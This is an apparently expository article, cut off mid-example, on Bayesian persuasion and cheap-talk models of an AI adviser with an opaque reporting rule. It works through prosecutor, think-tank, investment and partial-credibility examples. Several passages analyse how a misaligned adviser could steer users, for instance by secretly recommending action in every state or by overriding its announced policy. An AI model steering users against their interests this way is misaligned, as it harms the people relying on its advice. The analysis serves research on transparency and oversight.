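# Bayesian persuasion by an AI adviser whose reasoning the human cannot inspect

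## When the human knows how the adviser decides what to say

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what the other learns. An adviser has information that a human lacks, and it wants her to act in a particular way. It can choose which facts she learns and how precisely she learns them, but it cannot pay her, threaten her or change what her options are worth to her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form, and economists have since used it to study school grades, bank stress tests, medical research and the placement of police patrols.

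Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI adviser that observes the facts and pursues a goal different from its user's. The user is at a disadvantage, but it helps her greatly that she knows the policy the AI uses to turn facts into messages. Most people who take advice from an AI system don't know its policy. The case in which the human does know it is the baseline for measuring what they lose.

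### The parts of the model

The *state* is the unknown fact that determines which action is best for the human. Before any message arrives, she assigns a probability to each possible state. These probabilities are her *prior*, and in the standard model the adviser starts from the same prior. The adviser's *reporting rule* gives the probability of each message in each state. A rule can be as simple as "always report the state", or it can involve chance. For example, when the state is bad, the adviser might admit it seven times in ten and otherwise claim the state is good. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists other names for a reporting rule, including signal, information structure, experiment and data-generating process.

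Events run in a fixed order. The adviser picks a rule, and the human observes which rule it picked. Chance then draws the state, the rule produces a message, the human reads it, and she chooses. Between reading and choosing she revises her prior into a *posterior*, the probability she gives each state once she has the message. Bayes' rule tells her how. With two states, good and bad, and a message m:

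P(good given m) = P(m given good) × P(good) ÷ [P(m given good) × P(good) + P(m given bad) × P(bad)]

P(good) and P(bad) are her prior. The other two quantities, the chance of this message in the good state and its chance in the bad one, come from the reporting rule. A human who does not know the rule can only guess them, and the wording of the message does not help her. Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a message in this model has no meaning beyond the posterior it produces, so "I strongly recommend this" tells her nothing if the adviser writes it in every state.

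### A worked example

Suppose a human must decide whether to take up some proposal. The chance that the state is good is 0.3. Acting pays her +1 if the state is good and −1 if it is bad, and declining pays 0. The adviser wants her to act whatever the state. (Where no author's name stands beside a number for this example, the number is own arithmetic from these payoffs.)

If her probability for the good state is p, acting earns her p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so she acts when p is above 0.5 and declines when it is below. On the prior alone, acting would earn her −0.4, so she declines. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the usual convention is that she does what the adviser prefers, which is to act. This convention makes little difference, since the adviser could instead raise her probability slightly above 0.5 and lose almost nothing.

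An adviser that always reports the truth gets the human to act 30 percent of the time. One that recommends action in every state never gets the human to act, because a human who knows this rule learns nothing from the recommendation and keeps their belief at 0.3. A rule between these two can get the human to act more often than either.

In the good state it should always recommend action. Holding the recommendation back there would lose an action and would also make the recommendation weaker evidence on the occasions when it did appear. So the only open choice is how often to recommend action in the bad state. Call that probability q. Bayes' rule gives the human's posterior after a recommendation to act:

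0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q)

The human follows the recommendation if this posterior is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7q ≤ 0.3, or q ≤ 3/7. The adviser recommends "act" with probability 0.3 + 0.7q, which grows with q, so it sets q to 3/7. The posterior is then exactly 0.5 after "act" and 0 after "decline", and the human acts with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

| Chance of "act" in the bad state | Human's posterior after "act" | How often she acts | Her average payoff |
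|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full truth) | 1 | 30% | +0.30 |
| 1/5 | 0.68 | 44% | +0.16 |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.46 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 (always "act") | 0.30 | 0% | 0 |

*Own arithmetic. In every row the adviser recommends "act" whenever the state is good.*

The drop between the third row and the fourth shows that an adviser that overreaches even slightly loses all its influence, because the human should then ignore every recommendation it sends.

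A subtler rule, with more messages or finer shades of enthusiasm, could not get the human to act more than 60 percent of the time. She acts only when her posterior probability that the state is good is at least 0.5, so the state must be good in at least half the cases where she acts. It is good in 30 of every 100 cases, so she can act in at most 60. Yachbes and Tardos use the same bound in their own model, where an adviser can induce its favoured answer to a yes-or-no question at most twice as often as that answer is true.

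Kamenica and Gentzkow first told this story about a courtroom, with the same numbers. A prosecutor wants convictions. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The judge convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

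Out of 100 defendants, then, she convicts 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. She is right 70 times, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing from the prosecutor.

The human in the running example is in the same position. She acts 60 times in 100, gaining 1 on 30 of those occasions and losing 1 on the other 30. Her total is zero, the same as if she had always declined, whereas a truthful adviser would have left her with an average of 0.3 per decision. She has not been deceived, since she knows that half the recommendations to act are wrong, and following them is not a mistake because she would do no better by declining.

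Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human does no better than she would with her prior alone when the AI advises on any number of yes-or-no questions with statistically independent answers, if the AI wants as many yes answers as possible and she wants as many correct answers as possible. The single question in the running example is the simplest such case. When the answers are correlated, she can do better, because a recommendation on one question also gives her information about the others, and the AI can no longer control each of her beliefs separately. Her score never exceeds 1.5 times what she would get from the prior alone, and the best case they construct, with six questions, gives a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26.

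A person can also gain nothing from a report when they have more than two options. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), a head of state commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm that can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank is fully reliable and the leader chooses the report that is best for the leader, the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without any report.

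### Beliefs must average to the prior

The 60 percent reflects a constraint called *Bayes plausibility*, which requires the posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, to average to the prior. The proof takes two lines, and both sums run over all the messages the rule can produce.

Sum of P(m) × P(good given m) = sum of P(m and good)

Sum of P(m and good) = P(good)

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one message arrives each time, so every case in which the state is good belongs to one message. In the running example, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

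So a transparent adviser cannot make the human more optimistic on average, whatever words or evidence it chooses. If some messages raise her hopes, others must lower them. But the adviser can choose how much each message raises or lowers them. In the example, it puts all the disappointment into one message, which lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0. This doesn't hurt the adviser, because she would have declined at 0.3 anyway. Lowering her belief all the way to 0 in some cases lets the adviser raise it to 0.5 in as many others as possible.

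Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some reporting rule produces it. They give a formula for the rule. The probability of a message in a given state is the posterior that the message should produce for that state, multiplied by how often the message should arise and divided by the state's prior. For "act", this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 in the good state and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 in the bad state. The adviser can therefore start with the beliefs it would like to induce and derive the rule from them.

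The proof depends on the human computing her posteriors from the rule the adviser actually uses. If she has the wrong rule in mind, she can end up more optimistic, on average, than her prior warrants.

### The concave envelope

Working backwards from beliefs lets us draw the adviser's problem as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the human's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the adviser's payoff. In the running example, the payoff is 1 if the human acts and 0 if she does not, so the graph is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5.

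Suppose the adviser induces two posteriors, one on each side of the prior, and a straight line joins the points on the graph at those posteriors. By Bayes plausibility, the adviser's average payoff is the height of that line at the prior, 0.3. Telling the full truth induces posteriors of 0 and 1, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a height of 0.3 at the prior. Inducing 0.1 and 0.5 does better, with a height of 0.5. The line that is highest at the prior runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and gives an average payoff of 0.6.

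Doing this for every prior gives a new curve, the *concave envelope* (or concavification) of the step, which is the smallest concave function that is never below the original graph. In the example, it equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the most a transparent adviser can obtain, its *commitment payoff*, is always the height of this envelope at the prior. Persuasion helps the adviser wherever the envelope lies above the graph, which here means at every prior strictly between 0 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, the human acts without being persuaded, so the adviser does best to say nothing.

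The method predates the model, and Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, two of the game theorists whom the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained between 1966 and 1968. One worry at the time was that American negotiating tactics might reveal to the Soviets what was in the American arsenal. The problem of how much an informed player should reveal through its behaviour turned out to have the same mathematics as the prosecutor's problem.

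The envelope also shows when a self-interested adviser will tell the truth. Full disclosure is best for the adviser if its payoff is a convex function of the human's belief, and silence is best if the function is concave. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and a fixed target of his own. He commissions a fully revealing study when the social optimum has more than half the weight, and no study when it has less than half. The human in the running example gains nothing from the advice because her adviser wants her to act in every state and its payoff is a step function of her belief. She may gain a good deal from an adviser whose preferences are closer to hers.

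### What "transparent" takes for granted

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, call the classic set-up a "transparent commitment benchmark". The phrase covers at least five separate assumptions:

1. The human knows the reporting rule.
2. The rule binds the adviser after it has learned the state.
3. The human sees whatever the rule produces, and the adviser cannot suppress or doctor it.
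4. The human knows what the adviser wants.
5. The human shares the adviser's prior, updates by Bayes' rule and then does what is best for herself.

An adviser can satisfy either of the first two without the other. It might announce a rule and break it, or follow a rule that nobody else has read. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies the second case, in which the human does not know the rule at first and estimates it over many rounds by comparing each message with the state she observes afterwards. Zhang and Li study a platform that follows a fixed policy on some occasions and uses its discretion on others. The user cannot see the policy or tell whether a given recommendation came from it or from the platform's discretion.

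Binding matters because the adviser will sometimes want to break its own best rule. In 40 cases out of 100 the rule calls for "decline", though the adviser would rather say "act". If it said "act" every time and the human knew it, her posterior would stay at 0.3 and she would never act, whereas under the rule she acts in 60 percent of cases. An adviser with no binding is engaged in *cheap talk*, meaning claims that nothing backs, and one whose rule binds it only sometimes has partial commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow think full commitment is a fair approximation in a number of real settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in Brady v. Maryland. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. Schools publish their grading policies, and some organisations have a reputation to lose.

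The third assumption can be relaxed, at least while the first holds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the adviser conceals some or all of what it finds, as long as the human knows which investigation it ran and can verify whatever it tells her. Both conditions are hard to meet when an AI adviser searches a hundred documents and cites four.

Knowledge of the adviser's motive is an odd item on this list, because a human who knows the adviser's rule for choosing what to say doesn't need it. Bayes' formula doesn't include the adviser's motive, so a judge should draw the same conclusion from the same investigation whether an ambitious prosecutor or an impartial one designed it. Motive matters when the human can't see the rule, because she must then guess it, and her best clue is what an adviser with that motive would choose to say.

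A human who satisfies the fifth assumption along with the others cannot lose, on average, by listening, because she can always ignore the message and act on her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, limited rationality may be the cause. A false belief about the adviser's rule would produce the same harm. They also prove that no other communication game with the same payoffs gives the adviser more than its commitment payoff, which in the running example corresponds to the human acting 60 percent of the time. If she acts more often than that, she is wrong about something and losing by it.

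An AI adviser puts all five assumptions in doubt, though not equally. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) test language models as advisers with a stake in the outcome. They chose cheap talk over Bayesian persuasion as their framework because such a model speaks after it has seen the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. They also question the adviser's motive, because recommender systems optimise for engagement, sales assistants for purchases and negotiating agents for concessions, none of which need match what the user wants. Free-form text makes the first and fifth assumptions harder to meet. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), when the possible messages include every paragraph a language model might write, writing down the rule and computing exact updates from it both become intractable.

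Dughmi and Xu define a reporting rule as an algorithm that takes a state as input and outputs a message, possibly with some internal randomness. A deployed language model with frozen weights and fixed settings is very nearly such an algorithm, and in that sense it is bound to its rule. But the rule is whatever training produced, which may not be one that anybody announced, and the developer can replace the model next month. Above all, the user cannot read the rule or check it. The doubt about the first assumption therefore seems the most serious of the five, and it makes the others worse.

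### States fixed in advance, influence only by evidence

Another objection, familiar from discussions of AI alignment, is that the model requires the analyst to list every possible state before the adviser says anything. Two states are enough for the question "is this proposal good?", but a complete list is impossible in practice for the open-ended advice that people seek from AI systems.

A partial reply is that a state need not describe the world in full detail. Someone who only wants to know how a company's shares will move next week can define the states by the few quantities that bear on it, such as last quarter's sales. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly let the state stand for the most informative finding the adviser could produce, so they need not assume that it can discover the whole truth. This removes excess detail, but it does not help when the adviser brings up a possibility the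 human had never considered, because Bayes' rule can only shift probability among states already on her list.

The second half of the complaint has no comparable reply. In the model, a message can influence the human only by giving her evidence, which she weighs correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and anything else that would alter her payoffs, and a perfect Bayesian is immune to flattery, fatigue and repetition. Real people are susceptible to all three, and an AI system's messages might sway them by means other than evidence. If an adviser does this, 60 percent is no longer an upper limit, and the model no longer guarantees that listening cannot hurt.

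## An adviser whose reporting rule is completely hidden

Suppose the human in the running example receives the message "act" and has no idea how the adviser chose it. She knows the prior, her own payoffs and that the adviser always wants her to act. To update her belief, she also needs the probability that the adviser says "act" in each state, which she can only guess. The rule she believes the adviser is using is her *conjecture*, and an adviser is *opaque* if she has to guess its rule.

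She might first assume that the adviser uses the 3/7 rule a transparent adviser would choose, and so follow a recommendation to act. But an adviser that expects this has no reason to recommend anything else, so it recommends action in both states. She then acts every time and loses 0.4 per decision on average. If she corrects her assumption to "it always says act", the message leaves her belief at 0.3 and she never acts.

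A better conjecture about the adviser's rule doesn't help the human. In an *equilibrium*, each side does its best given what the other does, and the human's conjecture is correct. If one of the adviser's messages made her more likely to act than another, the adviser would always send that one, so every message it uses must give the same chance of action. Her posteriors also have to average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves her at 0.3 or below, where she certainly declines. Since the chance of action is the same after every message, she must decline after all of them.

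The messages can still carry some information. The adviser could leave her belief at 0.2 after one message and 0.4 after another, because she declines either way. But nothing it says changes what she does, and the 60 percent falls to zero.

The adviser bears the whole of this loss, because the human averaged 0 under its best public rule and still averages 0 now.

### Fixing the rule in secret changes nothing

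When the reporting rule is completely hidden, the adviser's messages are cheap talk, because nothing binds the adviser to a rule, the messages don't directly affect its payoff, and the human can't verify them. A language model with frozen weights might seem to be an exception, because its developer set the rule before the model saw any input.

Settling the rule in advance makes no difference if the human can't see it. *On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) models this case with an adviser that picks a whole reporting rule the human never observes. The adviser's average payoff from a rule is a sum over the states, which in the running example is 0.3 times its payoff in the good state plus 0.7 times its payoff in the bad one. The human's response to each message depends on her conjecture about the rule, and a secret change to the rule doesn't alter that conjecture. So the adviser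 can switch to a message that works better for it in the bad state without weakening its message in the good state. The best secret rule therefore picks whichever message works best in each state, as would an adviser that chose its message after seeing the state.

If the human believes the adviser follows the 3/7 rule, the adviser can raise the rate of action from 60 percent to 100 percent by secretly changing 3/7 to 1. If it made the same change in public, she would stop acting altogether. Her reaction to the rule, rather than the mere fact that the rule is fixed, restrains a transparent adviser. A developer who trains a model to maximize how often users act, while taking their trust as given, will end up with a model that always recommends action.

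### Why secrecy cannot raise the adviser's average

Hiding its reporting rule gives the adviser no advantage on average, provided the human isn't fooled, even though secrecy lets the adviser do things she would punish if she saw them.

In equilibrium, an adviser with a hidden rule can't get more than the commitment payoff, which is the most a transparent adviser can get from any rule. To see why, take any equilibrium with a hidden rule R. The human's conjecture about the rule is correct, so she computes her posteriors from R and takes the best action given those posteriors after each message. If a transparent adviser announces R, the human computes the same posteriors, the same actions are still best for her, and the adviser's average payoff is the same. A transparent adviser can therefore always match an opaque one by publishing the opaque one's rule.

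The definitions in Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020) show the same relation. An equilibrium has to satisfy three requirements: the human's beliefs follow from the adviser's actual reporting rule by Bayes' rule, her actions are best given those beliefs, and in every state the adviser sends the best message available to it. An outcome under commitment has to satisfy only the first two. In the running example, the third requirement rules out every outcome in which the human acts.

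The proof relies on six conditions.

1. Both sides start from the same prior, and the averages use that prior.
2. The human's conjecture matches the rule of the particular adviser she is dealing with. It is not enough for her to know how advisers behave on the whole, because a dishonest one could then profit from the honesty of the others.
3. She updates by Bayes' rule and does what is best for herself.
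4. When she is indifferent between actions, she treats a transparent adviser at least as favourably as an opaque one.
5. The adviser's payoff depends on the state and on her action, but not on which message it sent.
6. The transparent adviser has the same information as the opaque one, can choose any rule the opaque one could, and keeps to the rule it publishes.

The result concerns averages, so an opaque adviser may still do very well in a particular case.

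If an adviser benefits from keeping its rule secret, at least one of these conditions must fail. The most obvious possibility is that its users are wrong about the rule. If they are not fooled, the adviser should want to publish it.

### The price of transparency

Li and Zhu define the *price of transparency* as the adviser's equilibrium payoff when its rule is hidden, divided by its payoff when the rule is public. They show that this ratio is at most 1, so making the rule public does not lower the adviser's payoff. They had in mind settings such as cyber defence, where a defender who misleads attackers might expect a disclosure requirement to reduce its payoff.

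It can equal 1, because the extra constraint on a hidden adviser sometimes doesn't lower its payoff. Li and Zhu prove this for a class of games that includes every zero-sum game, assuming that a suitable equilibrium exists. In a zero-sum game, whatever helps the human hurts the adviser by the same amount. Useful information can only help her, so the adviser does best to tell her nothing, and she does best to ignore its advice. This is true even if the adviser publishes its rule. The running example is not zero-sum, since both sides want action in the good state, and a transparent adviser's influence depends on that shared interest.

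At the other end, the running example gives 0 ÷ 0.6, a ratio of 0. That figure depends on the zero point chosen for the adviser's payoff. If the adviser received 2 for action and 1 otherwise, its incentives would be the same, but the ratio would be 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.63. The direction of the comparison holds either way, but the size of the ratio means little by itself.

Li and Zhu also prove that the price can come arbitrarily close to 0, though their proof doesn't quite use the ratio they define. Their game, taken from the paper that founded the study of cheap talk, has only negative payoffs, and they point out that dividing one payoff by the other would suggest the opposite conclusion. They instead compare how quickly the adviser's losses shrink under each arrangement as its interests approach the human's.

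### Vague advice from a slightly biased adviser

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the adviser's preferred action changes with the state, and the adviser can communicate a good deal even though its reporting rule is hidden.

Suppose someone asks an AI adviser what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share is the state, and it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Her loss is the square of the distance between the share she invests and the right share. The adviser wants her to invest 0.1 more than the right share, and its loss is the square of the distance between the share she invests and that higher target. This 0.1 is the adviser's *bias*.

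Exact advice can't survive here. If she took the adviser's numbers at face value, it would add 0.1 to each of them. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would add more. Rough advice can survive, however. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at some share k. After "low" she knows that the right share lies between 0 and k, and she invests k/2. After "high" she invests (1 + k)/2. For the cut to hold, an adviser that sees a state of exactly k must be indifferent between the two messages, so its target of k + 0.1 must lie halfway between her two responses:

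k + 0.1 − k/2 = (1 + k)/2 − (k + 0.1)

The solution is k = 0.3. She invests 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At a state of 0.3, the adviser's target is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both investments. It prefers to report "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

The "low" interval is less than half as wide as the "high" one. When an adviser wants her to invest more, its recommendations to invest little are more believable and can be more precise.

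Sobel and Crawford show that, under standard assumptions, the adviser in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) applies the same indifference condition at every cut and finds that neighbouring intervals differ in length by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1 the difference is 0.4, which leaves room for intervals of 0.3 and 0.7 but not for a third. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, with the lowest about 0.02 wide and the highest about 0.26. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals don't fit, and the adviser can tell her nothing.

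A transparent adviser with the same bias would tell her the exact state. Its average loss is her average squared error plus the square of its bias. The bias is fixed, so the adviser minimizes its loss by eliminating her error.

| Bias of 0.1 | Human's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Hidden rule, two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Transparent rule | 0 | 0.010 |

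*Own arithmetic, from the payoff formulas in Li and Zhu.*

With two vague words, the adviser removes 63 percent of the loss the human would suffer without advice. Opacity still hurts both sides, whereas in the running example it hurt only the adviser. Here the adviser loses about four times as much as it would with a public rule, and with a bias of 0.01 it loses 34 times as much. As the bias shrinks, the transparent adviser's loss falls in proportion to the square of the bias, while the opaque adviser's loss falls only in proportion to the bias. Li and Zhu use this difference to reach their lower limit.

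The two sides may not settle on the informative equilibrium. If the human ignores every message, the adviser may as well babble, and if it babbles, she is right to ignore it. Dean notes that this babbling equilibrium is always available, and that the words have no natural meaning here, so the names of football teams would work just as well as "low" and "high".

### When the adviser wants the same thing in every state

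Many advisers care only about what the human does, regardless of the state. A salesperson, for example, wants the commission whether or not the product suits the customer. Lipnowski and Ravid study advisers of this kind. They call the motives "transparent" because the human knows what the adviser wants, although she can't see its reporting rule.

Their leading example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. Before any advice, each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is the good one, and at exactly 75 percent he is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he does nothing.

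If he believed whatever the think tank told him, it would always recommend the second reform. It can fix this by making that recommendation less informative. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when the first one is good. When he hears this recommendation, he is exactly 75 percent sure that the second reform is good, and he follows the recommendation half the time. The think tank then gets 1 on average, the same as when it recommends the first reform, because he always follows that recommendation. It therefore has no reason to lie, and it does better than the 0 it would get by staying silent.

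If the think tank could commit to a public reporting rule, it would get 5/3. Its best public rule is the same as its hidden one, but the lawmaker would then follow every recommendation of the second reform, the think tank's favourite (own arithmetic). When the rule is hidden, he ignores that recommendation half the time, which leaves the think tank worse off. The lawmaker gets the same information either way, so he is equally well off.

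Lipnowski and Ravid use this device to prove a general theorem. Say that a rule *secures* a payoff if every message in it, when believed, would bring the adviser at least that much. Full honesty secures 1 for the think tank, since its two recommendations would bring 1 and 2. The theorem is that an opaque adviser can reach a payoff above what silence brings if and only if some rule secures it. The adviser can always blur a message that would bring more than the secured payoff, but it has no similar way to improve a message that would bring less. Its best payoff therefore depends on how much it can get from its worst message.

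The graph used for the concave envelope also shows this result. A transparent adviser can join two points on the graph with any straight line, but an opaque adviser can use only flat lines because all its messages must bring it the same payoff. The opaque adviser's best payoff is the height of the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve that is never below the graph and never falls and then rises.

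The think tank's graph dips because its payoff is 1 when the lawmaker is fairly sure of the first reform, 0 when he is undecided and 2 when he is fairly sure of the second. The envelope fills in the dip up to a height of 1. In the running example, the graph is a single step up from 0 to 1 with no dip, so the envelope is the same as the graph, and its height at a belief of 0.3 is zero.

Talking can thus help an opaque adviser with a fixed goal only if the adviser would do better whichever way the human's belief moved. The number of options therefore matters. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a seller who wants to sell one of several products, all equally promising at the outset, and doesn't care which. The seller can do no better than to tell the buyer truthfully which product is best, and the buyer can believe it. With only one product, the same seller has nothing credible to say. *Clearly Biased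 Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) had already shown that an expert with a known bias can be credible when it makes comparisons across several dimensions. A shopping assistant that earns the same commission on every laptop might be trusted to say which laptop is best, but not whether the customer needs one.

These equilibria are delicate because they require the lawmaker to follow the think tank's favourite recommendation exactly half the time. If he followed it slightly more often, the think tank would always make it, and if he followed it slightly less often, the think tank would never make it. Lipnowski and Ravid also show that, with finitely many states and actions, an opaque adviser at almost any prior either gets its favourite outcome outright or would do strictly better with commitment.

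### An expert that wants to be followed

In all these models the adviser cares only about what the human does, not about what it said to her. Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025), in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, relax this assumption by extending the geometric method to messages that affect the sender's payoff directly. Mutluer (2025), in *Influence Motivated Communication*, finds a case in which caring about the message achieves much of what commitment would.

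In Mutluer's model, an expert reviews a product for a consumer. The product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buying it brings the consumer +1 if the quality is high and −1 if it is low. The consumer also has a private opinion about the quality, which is right with probability p, between 0.5 and 1. The expert gets β if the consumer buys, plus 1 if the consumer follows the review's advice, whether that was to buy or not. No one can see the expert's reporting rule, and nothing commits the expert to it.

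If β is below p ÷ (1 − p), only one equilibrium has informative reviews. In that equilibrium, the expert always praises a high-quality product and praises a low-quality one with probability (1 − p) ÷ p. Mutluer then considers an expert that cares only about sales but can commit to a public rule. If the consumer's own opinion is not too accurate, that expert chooses the same probabilities.

Both experts limit their false praise, but for different reasons. The expert with commitment does so because the consumer can see its reporting rule and would stop listening if the rule allowed too much of it. The opaque expert does so because false praise might be ignored, and it has an intrinsic dislike of being ignored.

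The consumer, however, responds differently to the two experts. If p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, both experts praise low-quality products two times in three, and the consumer is indifferent between buying and not buying when praise conflicts with her own bad opinion. In that case she always buys if the expert has commitment, but only 44 percent of the time if it merely wants to be followed. Overall, she buys in 83 percent of cases with the first expert and 61 percent with the second (own arithmetic from Mutluer's formulas). The difference in purchase rates disappears as β approaches zero. Equilibria in which the expert gives the same review in every state are also possible.

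The same motive can be added to the running example, where the human has no private opinion. Suppose the adviser gets 0.5 when she acts and another 1 when she follows its recommendation. If she follows two-thirds of its recommendations to act, saying "act" earns it 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Saying "decline", which she always follows, also earns it 1. The adviser is then willing to use the 3/7 rule, and she acts 40 percent of the time, rising towards 60 percent as the reward for action shrinks. But both messages earn the adviser the same amount in either state, so it has no reason to prefer that rule to any other. In Mutluer's model, the adviser has such a reason in the high-quality state, because the consumer is more likely to have a good opinion of a good product and therefore more likely to follow praise.

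An AI adviser would have an objective like this if its developer rewarded it mainly for the share of its recommendations that users accept, with a smaller bonus for sales. The developer would have to give full credit for advice against buying when the user follows it. A system rewarded only for purchases has the sales bonus β but no reward for accepted recommendations, and its reviews are cheap talk again.

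Such a reward would also give the adviser an incentive to predict what users will do anyway and recommend that. Mutluer finds that if the expert can see the consumer's opinion before writing the review, the consumer does no better on average by following the advice than by following her own opinion. An assistant can often infer which option a user favors from her earlier messages.

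## An adviser that keeps to its announced rule only some of the time

In the running example, an adviser that hides its reporting rule loses all its influence, but one that publishes its rule can keep all its influence if it breaks the rule rarely enough. A bank, for instance, might publish the policy its investment assistant follows and override that policy in weeks when it has a fund to sell. The customer has read the policy, but she can't tell whether it produced the recommendation in front of her.

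In a model by Lipnowski and colleagues, the adviser announces a reporting rule before chance draws the state. With probability χ, the announced rule produces the message. Otherwise, the adviser looks at the state and sends any message it likes. They call χ the adviser's *credibility*. Both sides know its value, but only the adviser learns whether the rule produced the message.

The adviser is transparent when χ = 1, and its messages are cheap talk when χ = 0. Hasani Balyani and colleagues in effect set χ to 0 by choosing cheap talk as their benchmark for language models. If a developer publishes a policy and mostly keeps its model to it, χ would be between 0 and 1.

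### How much rule-breaking the running example can bear

The human faces a mixture of two rules, the announced one and the one the adviser follows when it is free:

P(m given state) = χ × P(m given state, announced rule) + (1 − χ) × P(m given state, free choice)

She puts these probabilities into Bayes' formula as before. The adviser has published the first rule, but she has to work out the second from its motive. In the running example this is easy. If "act" persuades her, a free adviser will say "act" in both states. If the announced rule recommends action always in the good state and with probability q in the bad one, her posterior after "act" is

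0.3 ÷ [0.3 + 0.7 × (χq + 1 − χ)]

This reaches 0.5 only if χq + 1 − χ is at most 3/7. The adviser can reduce that sum by announcing a lower q, but even a perfectly honest rule, with q = 0, leaves it at 1 − χ. Persuasion therefore works only if χ is at least 4/7, or about 57 percent. Above that level, the best announcement is q = 1 − 4/(7χ).

| Credibility χ | Announced chance of "act" in the bad state | Actual chance | Posterior after "act" | How often she acts |
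|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 4/7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0% |

*Own arithmetic. The actual chance and the posterior in the last row assume that a free adviser still says "act".*

As χ falls, the announced rule has to become more honest to offset the false recommendations the adviser will make when it is free to depart from the rule. At χ = 0.8, the human acts wrongly in 30 cases out of 100, as she does with a transparent adviser. The announced rule accounts for 16 of these, and the adviser's interference for the other 14. If the adviser kept the old 3/7 announcement at any χ below 1, its interference would push her posterior below 0.5, and she would not follow its recommendation to act.

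When χ is below 4/7, no announced rule lets the adviser persuade the human to act. When it isn't bound by the rule, the adviser sends only the messages most likely to make her act, so she receives one of those messages in at least a share 1 − χ of the bad cases. With χ below 4/7, that share is above 3/7, and the state is bad more than half the time she receives one of them. At least one of these messages must then fail to persuade her, and because they are all equally likely to make her act, they all fail.

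The threshold is higher when the human is more sceptical to begin with. The adviser needs a credibility of at least 1/3 when the prior is 0.4, and at least 8/9 when the prior is 0.1. The threshold also depends on the assumption that every lapse serves the adviser. If the adviser instead tossed a coin between "act" and "decline" whenever it lapsed, and had no other messages, it could still sometimes persuade the human with a credibility as low as 0.4.

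The human also needs the right value of χ, which she might estimate from audited records of past advice. If she believes χ is 0.8 when it is 0.5, an adviser that announces the rule for 0.8 gets her to act 75 percent of the time, and she loses 0.15 per decision on average.

### The central bank example

In the running example, the human averages 0 at every level of credibility. The firm in the central bank example does best when the bank is somewhat unreliable.

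The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0), and the head of state who commissions the bank's report wants it to invest as much as possible. In a good economy, the firm earns 1 on a large investment and 3/4 on a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 on a large investment and 1/4 on a small one. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm therefore invests nothing if it believes the probability of a good economy is below 1/4, a small amount if between 1/4 and 3/4, and a large amount if above 3/4. With no report, it makes the small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

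With probability χ the bank publishes what the commissioned report finds, and otherwise it gives in to pressure and publishes what the leader wants.

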